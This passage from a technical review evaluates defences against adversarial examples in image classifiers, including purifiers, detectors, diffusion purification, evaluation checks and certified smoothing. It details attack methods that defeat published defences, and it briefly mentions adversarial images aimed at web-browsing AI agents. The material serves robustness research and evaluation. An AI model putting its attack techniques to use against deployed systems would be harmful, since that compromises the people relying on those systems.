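| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on attacks from an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 15% |
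| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

Only the last two defenses did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower the results published for those two. Of the other seven, five change the image before the network receives it and one is a detector.

Thermometer encoding also weakened adversarial training. The combination had a published accuracy of 80%, but a stronger attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone. The defense's designers had trained the network against a weaker attack suited to the encoding, so it never learned to resist the stronger one.

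### A denoiser trained to close the feature gap

The purifiers above work on pixels. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained one to reduce the feature gap itself. They began with an ordinary denoiser, a network that receives an adversarial image x′ and returns a cleaned image x̂ with pixels as close as possible to those of the natural image x. It removed much of the pixel noise but hardly helped the classifier, an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet. To find out why, they measured the relative gap at each layer l:

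‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

The remaining noise grew from layer to layer, and near the output the gap was almost as large as for images that had not been cleaned. They therefore replaced the pixel loss with

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the features. One version used the last convolutional layer and another used the logits. The classifier's weights stayed fixed, and training needed no labels. With the logit version, the gap at the output fell to about the level that random noise causes.

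| Defence | Natural images | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Pixel denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |
| Denoiser trained on features | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% |
| Denoiser trained on logits | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% |

The output of the denoiser trained on logits differed from the natural image even more than the adversarial image did, so the denoiser worked partly by adding its own perturbation that helped the classifier. It also protected a ResNet not used in its training, raising accuracy at a perturbation size of 16/255 from 38.4% to 71.7%. A version of the method came first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition, where the organisers tested each defence against all teams' attacks.

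This defence did well on the feature gap and the test score, but the attacks in the table were FGSM and a four-step version of it, both computed on the classifier without the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together. At 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%, and every attack aimed at a particular wrong class succeeded.

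The denoiser is differentiable and uses no randomness, so PGD needed no changes. Useful gradients had been available but the original test had not used them, so this was not gradient masking. Athalye and Carlini did not report the feature gap under their attack. But the logits must have moved far enough to change every correct prediction, so the gap the denoiser had closed must have reopened.

Liao and colleagues acknowledged that their attacks were "oblivious", meaning the attacker does not know about the defence. They considered white-box attacks less likely in practice. Athalye and Carlini replied that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place, and that many earlier defences withstood oblivious attacks.

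### Diffusion purification step by step

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it gradually. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model for a defence called DiffPure:

- Add noise to the input x′, giving √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · n, where n is random Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises from 0 to 1.
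- Remove the noise in many small steps. At each step, a network estimates how to change the image to make it more probable, and the method makes a small change of that kind and adds a little fresh noise.
- Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

For CIFAR-10 they mostly used t = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, this makes α about 0.90, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. A budget of 8/255 is 0.063 on that scale, so the noise's standard deviation is about five times the largest change an attacker can make to a pixel.

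Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of natural and adversarial images closer together, as measured by KL divergence. The theorem applies to any attack, including one that takes the purifier into account. Removing the noise cannot move the distributions further apart, because processing two distributions in the same way never increases the KL divergence between them.

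However, the theorem does not establish how small the gap becomes. If an attack changes all 3,072 pixel values by the full budget, the noise hides the change in each pixel but not the pattern as a whole. Along the direction of the perturbation, the noisy adversarial image is still about ten standard deviations from where the noisy natural image would be. A denoiser with no information about the pattern may still remove it, but the theorem cannot guarantee this. The theorem also compares whole distributions, so it does not rule out swaps between images of different classes.

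Another theorem bounds the distance between the natural image and the purified one by the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t. The bound is therefore smallest with no purification. Nie and colleagues use it to explain why t should not be too large, since heavy noise removes the subject of the image along with the perturbation.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure had 89.02% accuracy on natural images and 70.64% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same size without extra data had 65.24% under attack. When Nie and colleagues used the same diffusion model but removed the noise deterministically, accuracy fell to 39.86% under attack but rose slightly on natural images. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also attributes the defence's robustness mainly to randomness, not to a narrower distribution gap. Randomness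 can make a defence more robust, but it can also make gradients less useful to an attack, and this comparison alone does not show which happened here.

### Better gradients, lower scores

An exact gradient through DiffPure has to pass through every denoising step, which takes more memory than most researchers have. Nie and colleagues used the *adjoint method*, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards through the process. The method is exact in theory, but its accuracy in practice depends on the numerical solver.

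Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, approximated the denoising with fewer steps, so that they could compute the gradient directly. For the two smaller defences in their study that do not use diffusion, DISCO and SODEF, they computed it through the real defence. All these results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Defence | Gradient in the earlier test | Accuracy in the earlier test | Accuracy with direct gradients |
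| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP, another diffusion purifier | Approximation of the purifier | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP, a related purifier | Approximation of the purifier | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | Approximation of the purifier | 47.18% | 0.00% |
| SODEF | Adjoint method | 57.76% | 49.28% |

The classifier that SODEF protects scored 53.69% without it, so the defence had made the classifier less robust.

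The middle rows use the approximation that Athalye and colleagues introduced to break PixelDefend. By 2023, designers of purifiers were using it as their strongest test, but it overestimated GDMP's accuracy by more than 51 percentage points. When an attack that uses an approximate gradient finds few adversarial examples, the approximation may simply be poor.

The measured accuracy also depended on the attack. With Lee and Kim's gradients, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack but 46.84% under PGD with gradients averaged over 20 random purifications per step. AutoAttack's standard settings are not suited to random defences. The lower figure is similar to the accuracy of the 2017 Mądry network under attack, although the attacks and test images differ.

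*ADBM* (2024) points out that Lee and Kim's shortened process still does not give the full gradient. It also considers a rival method insufficient as implemented, even though that method does compute the full gradient. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in every earlier exact-gradient implementation they examined. They also averaged over more random purifications, up to 128 on CIFAR-10.

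Most earlier tests purified each finished adversarial image only once. If an image has a 20% chance of being misclassified after purification, it passes a single test 80% of the time, but an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *DiffHammer* that a single test underestimates this risk. When Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients and allowed for repeated submissions, accuracy fell below 17.19%. This figure is not directly comparable with Lee and Kim's 46.84%, because repeated submissions also change what counts as a successful attack.

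Kassis and colleagues then used the purifier in a fairer way, classifying several purified copies of the image and taking a majority vote. This kept some robustness against attacks with a pixel budget, but robustness dropped to about 0% under smooth changes that affect neighbouring pixels together, which denoising tends to leave in place.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that the attack behind that last figure limits how much the image changes by a perceptual measure, not how much each pixel changes. The result therefore shows that diffusion purification fails against some changes that people barely notice, but not that true robust accuracy is zero at 8/255.

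Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation of why purification can fail. The diffusion model is itself a neural network, so an attack can steer its estimates of which images are probable. Purification relies on those estimates to return a natural image, and under attack it instead produces images that the classifier gets wrong. They describe this as an attack on the model's weights, although the weights never change. Their theorem shows that an attack with correct gradients optimises the purifier's output, but it doesn't show how much damage is possible within a given budget, which can only be estimated by experiment.

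### Purification in 2026

Researchers still disagree about how to test purifiers. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes them as particularly susceptible to adaptive attacks with accurate gradients, and proposes a way to compute exact gradients with less memory. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers, but uses it with full gradients to allow comparison with adversarial training. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports better robustness than earlier purifiers under white-box attacks, but this is weak evidence given what happened to GDMP, because the attacks still approximate the purifier's gradient.

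*TARO* (2026) tests its new purifier with the low-frequency attack from DiffBreak. A DiffPure variant had 0.0% accuracy under this attack, while the new purifier did substantially better. The new purifier also resisted adversarial images made using the DiffPure variant. This is a stronger test than most, because few new defences are tested against an attack that broke their predecessors. However, the attack was designed around the earlier purifiers, and a later attack may exploit weaknesses specific to the new one.

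Simple forms of cleaning do worse. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studies AI agents that read web-shop pages, where the content provider could be the attacker. When the page image was compressed as a JPEG, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. With added random noise instead, accuracy was 39.6% and 12.1%. The study used only 60 pages, so the exact values are uncertain, but both drops are large.

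Keeping the purifier secret may not help much either. Wang, Zheng and colleagues made adversarial images using one public diffusion purifier and tested them on others they had no access to. At 4/255, the images succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across purifiers based on filtering, compression and diffusion. All the purifiers protected the same classifier, which may have made transfer easier, though attacks made on weak purifiers still transferred poorly to stronger ones.

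### Using the gap as an alarm

A detector only has to flag a suspicious input, not repair it. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse and colleagues (2017) used two-sample tests, including one based on maximum mean discrepancy, to compare a set of incoming inputs with a set of natural ones. The tests reliably flagged sets of 10 to 100 inputs that contained adversarial examples. Because these tests apply to a whole set and cannot identify which inputs are adversarial, the researchers also trained a classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples.

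*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detectors, including both of these. Some looked for unusual pixel statistics, others for unusual hidden features or unstable predictions. Attacks that took the detector into account could defeat all ten. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the detectors relied on properties that came from the attacks researchers had used, rather than properties intrinsic to adversarial examples.

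They also found cases where the two-sample test missed an attack. Gao and colleagues later responded with their kernel built from hidden features, which detects attacks that a Gaussian kernel misses, and with a version of the test that allows for adversarial images that depend on one another. But their reply does not rule out that an attacker who knows the improved test could narrow the gap.

The detector in the 2018 case study met a similar fate. *Local intrinsic dimensionality* estimates how many directions the data around an input can vary in, based on the distances to its nearest neighbours. Athalye and colleagues made adversarial examples that the classifier assigned to the wrong class with high confidence. The detector missed them, although the attack had ignored it completely. (The detector's designers stressed that they had not meant it as a defence.)

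In *GradID*, Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) use the intrinsic dimension of gradients to detect adversarial images. For each image, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the last layer or last few layers. They expect adversarial images to lie in steep, narrow regions of the loss, which should confine their gradients to fewer directions. To test a single image, they add its gradient to a reference set of gradients from natural images and check whether the set's intrinsic dimension changes noticeably.

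They report detection rates consistently above 92% on CIFAR-10, but mainly against standard attacks such as PGD, CW and AutoAttack, which are designed to fool the classifier, not the detector. Their definition of the gradient also uses the image's true class, which a deployed detector would not know. This makes the last-layer gradient close to zero for a natural image that the network classifies confidently and correctly, and large for one it misclassifies. If the experiments used true classes for the attacked images too, some of the separation between natural and attacked images would come from using the true class.

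### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a good detector implies a good classifier at half the perturbation budget. Suppose a classifier with a detector accepts and correctly classifies a natural image x, and rejects or correctly classifies every image within a distance ε of x. A new classifier can then take any input x′, search all the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and return the class that the original classifier assigns to that image.

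If x′ is within ε/2 of x, the search will find an accepted image, because x itself is in range. The image it finds is within ε/2 of x′ and so within ε of x. By assumption, its class is correct. The new classifier is therefore robust on x up to a budget of ε/2.

For example, if a detector and classifier meet the condition on 90% of images at 8/255, the new classifier is at least 90% robust at 4/255. False alarms count against the detector, so it cannot meet the condition by rejecting everything. The new classifier is impossible to run in practice because it must search every nearby image, but the result can be used to check whether a detector's claim is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 13 published detectors and found that the claims for 11 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. Either each of the 11 was a major unrecognized advance, or its detector had not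 been tested against a strong enough attack.

The reduction also implies that if nobody can build a highly robust classifier at 4/255, even with unlimited computing time, then nobody can build an equally robust detector at 8/255.

### Detectors that train against the attacker

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) assume that the attacker knows the detector. They keep the classifier fixed and train a copy of it as a verifier. During training, PGD searches for images that fool both the classifier and the verifier, and the verifier learns to classify them correctly. At test time, the system rejects an image if the verifier's probability for the classifier's prediction is below a threshold, which they set to reject about 5% of natural images.

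On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 57.2% of successful attacks on the classifier also got past the verifier, and two further attacks gave almost the same result. These attacks had to produce a particular wrong class, so an attacker who accepts any wrong class might do better. Another attack, which limited the L2 length of the perturbation to 3.0, got past the verifier 95.6% of the time. This limit is of a different type and is also larger, since changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of only 1.74.

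The verifier's training is close to ordinary adversarial training, as one would expect from Tramèr's argument. In one ablation, removing this adaptive training raised the share of attacks that got through from 53.8% to 99.8%. Training on attacks that also imitate the hidden features of the target class made the verifier more accurate on natural images but slightly worse at detection.

Older detectors did much worse when Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each one directly. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random natural one, so guessing gives 50%.

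| Detector | Attacks that got through | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained verifier | 57.2% | 79.1% |
| Classifier trained on hidden features | 98.0% | 3.0% |
| Feature distance from class averages | 100.0% | 0.6% |
| Energy, a score based on all the logits | 99.3% | 1.9% |
| Highest class probability | 99.4% | 2.7% |

An AUC near zero is worse than guessing. Under the direct attack, the detector based on feature distance scored the adversarial image as less suspicious than the natural one in more than 99% of comparisons. The attack reversed the gap that this detector measures while still making the classifier give the wrong answer. A gap seen under attacks that ignore it is therefore little evidence of what will happen under attacks that take it into account.

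## Tests that separate real robustness from a failed attack

An evaluator who doubts a high robustness score can test the attack as well as the defence. The easiest tests, which rerun ordinary attacks with different settings, come first. Later tests require a modified network, an attack built for the defence, or a mathematical proof.

### Warning signs

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues listed five results that a working attack should not produce:

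- A one-step attack breaks more images than an iterated one, although the iterated attack could take the same step and then continue.
- A gradient-free or transfer attack beats a white-box attack, which has more information.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images, although it could turn any image into one of another class.
- A larger budget does not break more images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples for images on which the gradient-based attack found none.

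Each of these is good evidence that the attack missed something. Their absence proves much less. Ma and colleagues ran the checks on the four defences whose gradients were most imbalanced, with one part of the attack's loss drowning out a more useful part. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each network misclassified, with their AutoAttack results added:

| Defence | FGSM | PGD | PGD, unlimited budget | Transfer | Gradient-free | AutoAttack |
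| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial interpolation | 23.06% | 27.52% | 100% | 10.89% | 24.80% | 63.54% |
| Feature scattering | 22.60% | 31.36% | 100% | 11.11% | 28.20% | 63.35% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 28.90% | 39.05% | 100% | 9.23% | 36.00% | 63.39% |
| Sense | 27.29% | 40.14% | 100% | 9.90% | 37.90% | 65.81% |

None of the warning signs appeared. Even testing 100,000 random points around each image that had survived PGD turned up no adversarial examples. Yet AutoAttack found adversarial examples for far more images than PGD had.

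The transfer attack was a weaker check than it looks, because its substitutes were trained only on natural images. The resulting error rates are close to the 8% to 10% that these networks get wrong without any attack. In a 2026 study of transfer between defences, Wang and colleagues found that, at 4/255, PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, while direct PGD fooled it 32.2% of the time. Images made on three other adversarially trained networks, all with different architectures, succeeded 6.8% to 7.4% of the time. A transfer check therefore needs a robust substitute, and even then it may miss many adversarial images that a direct attack would find.

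SPSA, the gradient-free attack, estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at randomly perturbed images, so even a good estimate is misleading if the true gradient of that loss is. When Ma and colleagues gave SPSA the two-stage loss from their own attack, its success rate rose from 24.8% to 40.3% on adversarial interpolation, from 28.2% to 45.6% on feature scattering and from 37.9% to 48.8% on Sense. All three of the new rates are higher than PGD's, so the warning sign does appear once SPSA has a suitable loss.

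Researchers still rely on these checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) argues that its defence does not obfuscate gradients, partly because accuracy falls as the budget grows and because Square Attack is the weakest of AutoAttack's four parts. Some masked networks would also show both results. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) concludes that most of its models have no gradient masking because SPSA is weaker than PGD against them. Its version of SPSA estimates each gradient from 16 or 32 samples, compared with 8,192 in Ma and colleagues' test, so it would often be weaker than PGD whether or not gradients were masked. The same check did flag one type of model in the study, and that result is more informative than all the passes.

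### Indicators of attack failure

Warning signs compare the results of finished attacks. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, instead look inside a single attack for known faults. They define six indicators, each with a remedy:

| Indicator | When it fires | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is exactly zero, or computing it causes an error | Approximate the faulty component |
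| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more between almost identical images | Average the gradient over many samples |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that isn't one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving noticeably when the attack stopped | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the attacker's substitute but not the defended model | Attack the whole defence |
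| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

An evaluator computes the first two indicators on a few images before running the attack, because running an attack with useless gradients would waste computing time. The next three can be computed only after the attack has finished. The last is for attacks that still fail even though none of the other indicators has shown a problem.

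The incomplete-optimisation indicator tracks the lowest loss the attack has reached so far, where lower is better for the attacker. It fires if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement. For example, if the lowest loss fell from 2.0 to 0.5 and then to 0.4 in the last ten steps, those steps account for 0.1 of the 1.6 improvement, or about 6%, so the attack needs more steps. Like FOSC, the convergence measure used for TRADES, this indicator cannot detect an attack stuck on a plateau, because the loss has stopped improving there too. The unlimited-budget attack is meant to catch that case.

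Pintor and colleagues applied the remedies to seven defences with known flaws, with 100 test images each. Accuracy fell from 95% to 1% for a network trained to saturate its last layer, from 67% to 9% for Xiao and colleagues' network, and from 48% to 0% for an ensemble that its designers had tested with ten PGD steps. The right loss also depended on the defence. For a detector that gives nearly equal scores to every class on unusual inputs, APGD reduced accuracy to 2% with cross-entropy but only to 20% with the DLR loss, because the DLR denominator became extremely small.

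PGD in four popular attack libraries had a fault called silent success, in which it returned the last image of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the network. This fault makes a defence look more robust than it is, even without gradient masking.

Pintor and colleagues warn that an evaluation can pass all six indicators and still overestimate robustness. This probably happens with imbalanced gradients. They are neither zero nor random, and PGD with an unlimited budget succeeded on every image in Ma and colleagues' test, so at least three of the indicators would probably not detect them.

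### Planting an adversarial example

The most direct way to test an attack is to give it a problem with a known solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this by replacing the network's last layer. For each test image x, an evaluator

- samples random points well inside the box around x, and one or more at its edge
- passes them all through the unchanged feature extractor F
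- trains a new two-class linear layer that puts x and the inner points in one class and the edge points in the other
- runs the original attack on x against this new classifier.

Every edge point is now an adversarial example within the budget, so an attack that finds none has failed. An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. The evaluator also tries random sampling with about the same number of queries, because passing the test is little evidence of a good attack if random sampling can pass it too. Moving the decision boundary closer to the edge points makes the test harder.

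The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed the test. In the most extreme case, the attack on a defence by Sarkar and colleagues found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images. This result led Zimmermann and colleagues to a bug in the evaluation code, which let the batch-normalisation statistics change during the attack. After they held the statistics constant and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly, and the accuracy of the defence, which nobody had broken before, fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

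The test can rank attacks, as the results for hidden-space separation show. This defence, by Mustafa and colleagues, moves classes apart in feature space. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder, the success rates of ordinary PGD and APGD fell, while FAB still found an adversarial example every time. FAB was also the most effective of the three against the real network.

The test wrongly passed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack moved images away from the class that the network predicted rather than from the correct class, so it sometimes corrected images that the network already got wrong. The test could not expose this mistake because the new classifier is always right about x. The other was the original evaluation of feature scattering, where the test was too easy because random sampling succeeded on more than 75% of the images. The test did flag adversarial interpolation,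 which had shown none of the 2018 warning signs.

A detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted example must escape detection. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass, because the detector may rarely reject anything in the new problem. In the inverted version, the attack must therefore find an example that the detector rejects. Yang and colleagues proposed a detector that examines hidden activations. The original attack on it scored 26% on the regular version and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced this attack with one that also matched the features of a harmless image. The new attack scored 99%, and the defence's accuracy dropped from 99% to below 12%.

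The planted-example test evaluates the attack, so an attack that fails it does not prove that the defence is weak. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a planted example may be easier to find than a natural one. The test keeps F but discards the original last layer. Zimmermann and colleagues match the new logits to the range of the old ones, which preserves the effect of very large logits, but gradients that conflict across ten classes may no longer conflict when only two remain.

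### Attacks built for the defence

An attack that passes these checks may still not suit the defence. Defence papers rarely included adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Even so, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used only known techniques to substantially lower the accuracy of all 13 recent defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Researchers had often taken an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adjusting it for the new one.

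The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues started with plain gradient descent on the whole defence and added complications only when that failed. They focused mostly on the loss and found that many evaluations used one that was not *consistent*, meaning that a higher loss did not reliably mean a better attack. Even a perfect search using such a loss can return an image that fails to fool the defence. For example, an attack on a classifier with a detector might maximise confidence in a wrong class, even though the detector rejects images with unusually high confidence. More steps would then make the result worse. This problem differs from gradient masking because every gradient may be correct.

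Several papers reported that adding a new component to adversarial training increased robustness. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training had been too weak.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences they studied. Pintor and colleagues describe a later tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, that searches over attacks, settings and losses. It finds somewhat more adversarial examples than AutoAttack but needs much more computation. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether AI agents can break published defences on their own.

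### Attacking the gap itself

If a defence claims to narrow the feature gap, the evaluator should measure the gap again under the strongest attack available. As Pintor and colleagues point out, AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. The measured gap for that image is then zero. Suppose AutoAttack breaks 40 of 100 images and moves their features by 5 each, while the features of the other 60 could move by 2 without causing an error. The average measured gap would be 2.0 instead of 3.2. The evaluator should therefore keep the most damaging image found for every input, even if it did not cause an error.

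A more direct test is to make the gap the attacker's goal:

maximise ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ over all x′ in the box

The search has to start from a random point, because the distance is at its minimum at x. This attack does not use the last layer or the softmax, so very large logits cannot make its gradient vanish, although rounding inside F would still block the gradient.

The result is a lower limit on how far the features can move, so it can refute a claim that the gap is small but cannot confirm one. It also counts harmless movement. To look for harmful movement only, the evaluator can maximise (w_j − w_y) · F(x′) for each wrong class j, where w_j and w_y are the last-layer weights for the wrong and the correct class. Apart from a constant, this is the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's logit.

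Another option is to choose a natural image x* from a different class and minimise ‖F(x′) − F(x*)‖. Sabour and colleagues introduced such attacks to study features, and Tramèr and colleagues found them effective against many detectors because the attacked image has features that look natural. LAFEAT, an attack from 2021, also uses hidden layers, not only the output.

Comparing the old and new measurements helps to separate the possible explanations:

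| Gap under the stronger attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grows | Falls | The earlier attack had failed, so both figures were too favourable |
| Grows | Stays the same | The extra movement is harmless, or the attack has missed the harmful directions |
| Stays small | Falls | The correct class's lead is too small for even a small gap to be safe |
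| Stays small | Stays the same | The defence may be robust, unless a better attack exists |

### Limits from the other side

Only a proof can rule out a better attack. A simple proof bounds the feature gap by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance. For example, a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows perturbations of length up to 1.74. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, such a perturbation can move the features by at most 1.74 × 2¹⁰, or about 1,800. This limit is valid but far too high to guarantee anything about a typical network. *DeepDefense* derives a similar product from the slopes at the natural image, but it is only an approximation because the slopes can change elsewhere in the box of allowed images.

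*Randomised smoothing* gives more useful guarantees for large networks. It classifies many copies of an image, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and takes a majority vote. If the winning class gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 length below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. In practice p is an estimate from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability. It involves no attack and no gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate it.

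Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, list certified accuracies on ImageNet for two smoothing methods. The second column of the table converts each radius into the largest pixel budget that fits inside it, for the usual image size of 224 by 224:

| L2 radius | Pixel budget covered | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.3/255 | 56.0% | 71.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.7/255 | 45.0% | 53.6% |
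| 2.0 | 1.3/255 | 28.0% | 34.2% |
| 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 20.0% | 21.2% |

A common budget for ImageNet is 4/255, which allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to about 6.1. The largest radius in the table covers only half of that length, and at that radius about four in five images have no guarantee, though many of them may still be safe.

### False alarms

One would expect small gradients from real robustness as well as from masking. Wang and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers are much more concentrated around zero than those of ordinary ones. They suggest that robust networks effectively ignore many pixels. Small gradients stop PGD only if the computer rounds them to zero, which is why Pintor and colleagues' first indicator requires a gradient of exactly zero.

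Their unlimited-budget indicator is harder to interpret. It fired for all six recently published networks that they tested with APGD, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. For five of the networks, however, it fired on only two to five of the ten images tested. One of those five was by Carmon and colleagues. Ma and colleagues tested a network trained with the same method, and it kept 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack and 59.53% under their own ensemble, which was designed to find what AutoAttack misses. An attack that fails with an unlimited budget certainly has a fault, but the fault may have little effect within the usual budget.

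RobustBench uses a narrower check, which flags an evaluation if the gradient-free Square Attack lowers accuracy more than any of AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks. Pintor and colleagues note that this will miss some flawed evaluations, because adversarial examples are even harder to find without gradients.

### DRIFT

DRIFT puts one of four small filters, picked at random for each query, in front of an ordinary, frozen ImageNet classifier. Training makes the gradients through different filters as close to perpendicular as possible, so that a perturbation made for one filter is less likely to work with another. Guesmi and Shafique contrast this with gradient masking because the whole defence is differentiable. But random gradients are one of the three kinds of obfuscated gradients, and an attacker with a correct gradient for every filter can still get a poor estimate of their average.

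Their main adaptive attack averages five random gradients per step. They also report what happens to a ViT-B/16 classifier with more:

| Gradients averaged per step | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 57.62% | 37.51% |
| 10 | 44.39% | 24.81% |
| 20 | 38.57% | 18.47% |

Accuracy is still falling at 20 samples, so the attack has not converged and the headline results are too high. If DRIFT picks each of its four filters equally often, an attacker can compute the exact average gradient without sampling, using one pass through each filter. Five random draws include all four filters only 23% of the time. If the four gradients are perpendicular and equally long, a small step along their average increases the loss for every filter, at half the rate of a step aimed at that filter alone. Making gradients perpendicular therefore slows such an attack but does not stop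 it.

Guesmi and Shafique also ran an attack that averages gradients but treats the filters as if they changed nothing. A ResNet kept 60.19% accuracy under this attack, compared with 53.78% when they used the filters' real gradients. This approximation is meant for components without usable gradients, and here it made the attack weaker. In their text, they nevertheless highlight the 60.19% figure.

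One of their two checks for masking compared the slope given by the gradient with the actual change in the loss along random directions. The median difference was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they took as evidence that the gradients were informative. But an image of this size has 150,528 values and the median gradient length was 1.67, so the typical slope along a random direction is about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004, and the error was at least as large as that.

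In the other check, the loss looked smooth when plotted around an image. The plot extends 3/255 along each of two directions of length 1, so it reaches an L2 distance of at most 0.017. The budget of 4/255 allows an L2 distance of 6.1, more than 300 times as far. Neither check tests whether an average of five gradients leads an attack to an adversarial example.

The comparison with certified accuracy does not show that DRIFT is more robust either. At radius 1.0, DRIFT kept 55.34% accuracy on ResNet-50 under attack, while the smoothed network in the table above has a certified accuracy of 45.0%. The first figure is an upper limit on robust accuracy and the second is a lower limit, as Guesmi and Shafique acknowledge, so DRIFT could still be the less robust of the two.

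### DeepDefense

DeepDefense trains a network so that, at several layers, the gradient of the loss points in the same direction as the features. DeepDefense argues that this leaves the loss with little slope in directions perpendicular to the input, where most attacks are likely to work. The argument covers only the slope at the natural image, so the loss could still rise farther from it.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over five training runs. They attacked only images that all the compared networks classify correctly:

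| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 27.42% | 53.17% | 77.86% |
| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 74.57% |
| APGD | 0.12% | 42.52% | 57.82% |
| Square Attack | 8.13% | 27.90% | 57.25% |
| Targeted APGD | 0.00% | 28.04% | 19.35% |
| AutoAttack | 86.34% | 87.53% | 86.54% |

Square Attack lowers DeepDefense's accuracy 17 points further than PGD does, which is one of the 2018 warning signs. PGD also lowers DeepDefense's accuracy barely more than FGSM does, although the difference is more than 28 points against adversarial training. Targeted APGD removes most of the remaining accuracy. DeepDefense leads adversarial training by 50 points under PGD but trails it by almost 9 points under targeted APGD.

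The AutoAttack row cannot be right if every attack used the same settings, as the paper states. AutoAttack includes targeted APGD, so the ordinary network should score 0%, not 86.34%. An undefended network is a useful control because an attack that cannot break it is faulty.

DeepDefense reports that most of its gains are statistically significant over the five runs. This rules out luck in training as the explanation for those gains, but a weak attack would overestimate robustness in every run. RobustBench's flag would not help here, because targeted APGD lowers accuracy further than Square Attack does.
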